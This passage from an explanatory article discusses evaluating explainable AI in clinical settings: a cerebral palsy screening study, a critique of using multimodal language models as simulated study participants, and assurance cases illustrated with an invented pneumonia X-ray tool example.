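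Sporsem and colleagues see this as a way to build trust but warn that it could also create an illusion of understanding. Clinicians who find a plausible movement in a flagged segment may conclude that the model reasons as they do. When its output conflicts with their own assessment, they may question their own judgment first.

The study involved real clinicians and patients, which few experiments do, but it can't show whether the clinicians' trust was warranted. Clinicians can usually diagnose cerebral palsy confidently only when a child is one to two years old. About one in ten infants in the screening programme has the condition, so a group of nine would include about one on average. The hospital also let the team show a prediction only after the clinicians had decided on further treatment. This protected the infants, but it meant that nobody used the tool's prediction to make that decision.

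### Language models as simulated participants

Clinicians are expensive and hard to recruit, so researchers have looked for substitutes. In November 2026, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley proposed using multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*. They gave 14 models adapted versions of five human studies and told them to act as participants. They wanted to know whether the models would rank different explanations in the same order as people did, though they did not expect the scores themselves to match.

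They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for no relationship and −1 for opposite orders.

| Task | Average correlation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rate how likely one is to see a recommended film | 0.76 | Used only six of the original 21 explanations |
| Learn a rule from explained examples | 0.71 | Used artificial data instead of the original subject, blood alcohol |
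| Predict people's incomes with AI advice | 0.67 | The control condition had no AI advice, so the effect of explanations can't be separated from that of advice |
| Improve a diabetes model by changing its training data | 0.57 | Two recent models tended towards the opposite order |
| Rate the changes needed to get a loan | 0.51 | Compared the ratings with the size of the changes, not with people's ratings |

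These correlations are less impressive than they look. Three of the tasks had only three conditions to rank, and in that case the correlation without ties is

ρ = 1 − Σd²/4

where d is the difference between a condition's rank among people and its rank for the model. A model that swaps two neighbouring conditions still scores 1 − (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. Of the six possible orders, one scores 1 and two score 0.5, so a model that ranked the conditions at random would score at least 0.5 half of the time. In the income task, nine of the 14 models scored exactly 0.5. All 14 scores were positive, which is unlikely to be pure luck, but the models may share habits that make them agree with one another.

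The clearest failure was in a second reliance task, in which participants worked out someone's profession from a short biography. The language models did so well without help that explanations could add little, and Kenny and colleagues left the task out of their main results. The problem goes beyond this task, because people need an AI system's help mainly with things they find difficult, and a language model that can do the job unaided is a poor stand-in for them. In the diabetes task, only five of the 14 models showed agreement clearly above zero.

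Kenny and colleagues explain when a model's order can be trusted by comparing it to two badly adjusted thermometers. If both read three degrees too high, they still show which room is warmer. The order is certain to survive if

|εᵢ − εⱼ| < |μᵢ − μⱼ|

where μᵢ and μⱼ are people's average scores for two explanations, and εᵢ and εⱼ are the model's errors in estimating them. Suppose people rate explanation A at 5.0 and B at 4.5. A model that overrates both by one point gets the order right, while one that overrates A by 1.0 and B by 1.8 gets it wrong. But nobody can check this condition for a new explanation without people's scores, which the simulation was meant to make unnecessary. Collecting more responses from the model doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of what the model would answer.

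Simulated participants are especially weak evidence about human trust. None of the five tasks measured whether trust would fall if a system got worse. A language model that plays a refused loan applicant doesn't need a loan, and one that plays a doctor has no patient. At best, its answer predicts what such a person would write on a questionnaire, based on what other people have written. It can't show that the nurses on one ward distrust a tool because last year's software kept crashing. The model's supplier may also update it, so the same simulated study could give a different result a few months later.

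Kenny and colleagues recommend the method as a complement to user testing, and warn that misusing it could favour explanations that work well for models but badly for affected people. The method could still save clinicians' time, for example by eliminating the worst of ten designs before anyone tests the rest on doctors.

### Assurance cases

A hospital deciding whether to use a tool needs a way to combine a user study with other evidence. One way is an assurance case, a structured argument in which specific claims, each backed by evidence such as a test result, support a main claim about the system. Engineers use assurance cases to justify safety claims. In *Ethical Assurance* (2021), Burr and Leslie extend the method to ethical goals.

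*Trustworthy Assurance of Digital Mental Healthcare* (Burr and Powell, 2022) applied it to mental health technologies and developed templates for fairness and explainability with stakeholders. The explainability template, set out in the Alan Turing Institute's *Developing Trustworthy Assurance*, covers explanations of particular results and of how an organisation designed and ran the system. Its supporting arguments concern accountability, project governance, people's ability to make informed decisions, and effects over time. A comprehension test would provide evidence for only a small part of what the template covers.

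The templates also have places to describe the system, its context of use and the people it affects. These descriptions help in judging a user study, which may no longer apply if any of the three changes. Burr and Powell intend the templates as starting points for discussion and warn against treating them as checklists.

### An example for a clinical tool

Suppose a hospital is considering version 2 of a tool that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays and shows heatmaps. The main claim is that the hospital's emergency doctors can rely on the tool appropriately when assessing adults. Before testing, the hospital requires the tool to be at least 85% accurate in every age group. All the results below are invented.

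| Claim | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The tool is accurate here | 2,000 of the hospital's own X-rays | 90% correct |
| It is fair to older patients | The same X-rays, divided by age | 92% correct under 80, 78% at 80 and over |
| It is robust | X-rays with small changes in brightness and position | 2% of outputs change |
| The heatmaps are faithful | Hiding the highlighted area, or a random area of equal size | The score falls by 30 points on average, or by 4 |
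| Doctors rely on it appropriately | 60 of the hospital's doctors, with three minutes per case | They overrule 50% of wrong outputs with heatmaps and 35% without, and reject 4% of correct ones either way |

The user study went well. By the formula used for the software update, doctors and the tool together would be 91.4% accurate with heatmaps and 89.9% without them, compared with 90% for the tool alone. But the tool is not accurate enough for patients aged 80 and over, and the doctors' good results can't make up for that. The hospital could limit the main claim to adults under 80 and stop using the tool for older patients. It would then have to check that the study's result also held for the younger patients alone.

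The hospital should also ask whether doctors used the content of the heatmaps. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, a 2026 study, describes one way to find out. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled the reasons that accompanied an AI's recommended insulin dose without telling the clinicians. The hospital could similarly give some doctors heatmaps from other patients' X-rays. If these doctors caught as many errors as doctors with the real heatmaps, the real heatmaps probably help only by making doctors look again.

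The remaining mismatch between the study and practice is the error rate. The hospital made a quarter of the tool's outputs wrong, compared with a tenth in practice, to observe enough errors in a short study. Doctors may be less alert when errors are rarer, so after introducing the tool, the hospital could review cases in which a doctor agreed with the tool and later tests showed that both were wrong.

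When the supplier releases version 3, the hospital can quickly repeat the first four tests on stored X-rays. The study with doctors takes longer, but without it the hospital wouldn't know whether doctors could spot the new version's errors. It could keep using version 2 until it had run a smaller study focused on those errors.

An assurance case is still only as good as the claims in it. A supplier seeking approval could leave out the claim about older patients, and the rest of the table would look reassuring. Someone independent, such as a patients' group or an outside auditor, therefore needs to be able to add claims and ask for the evidence behind them.
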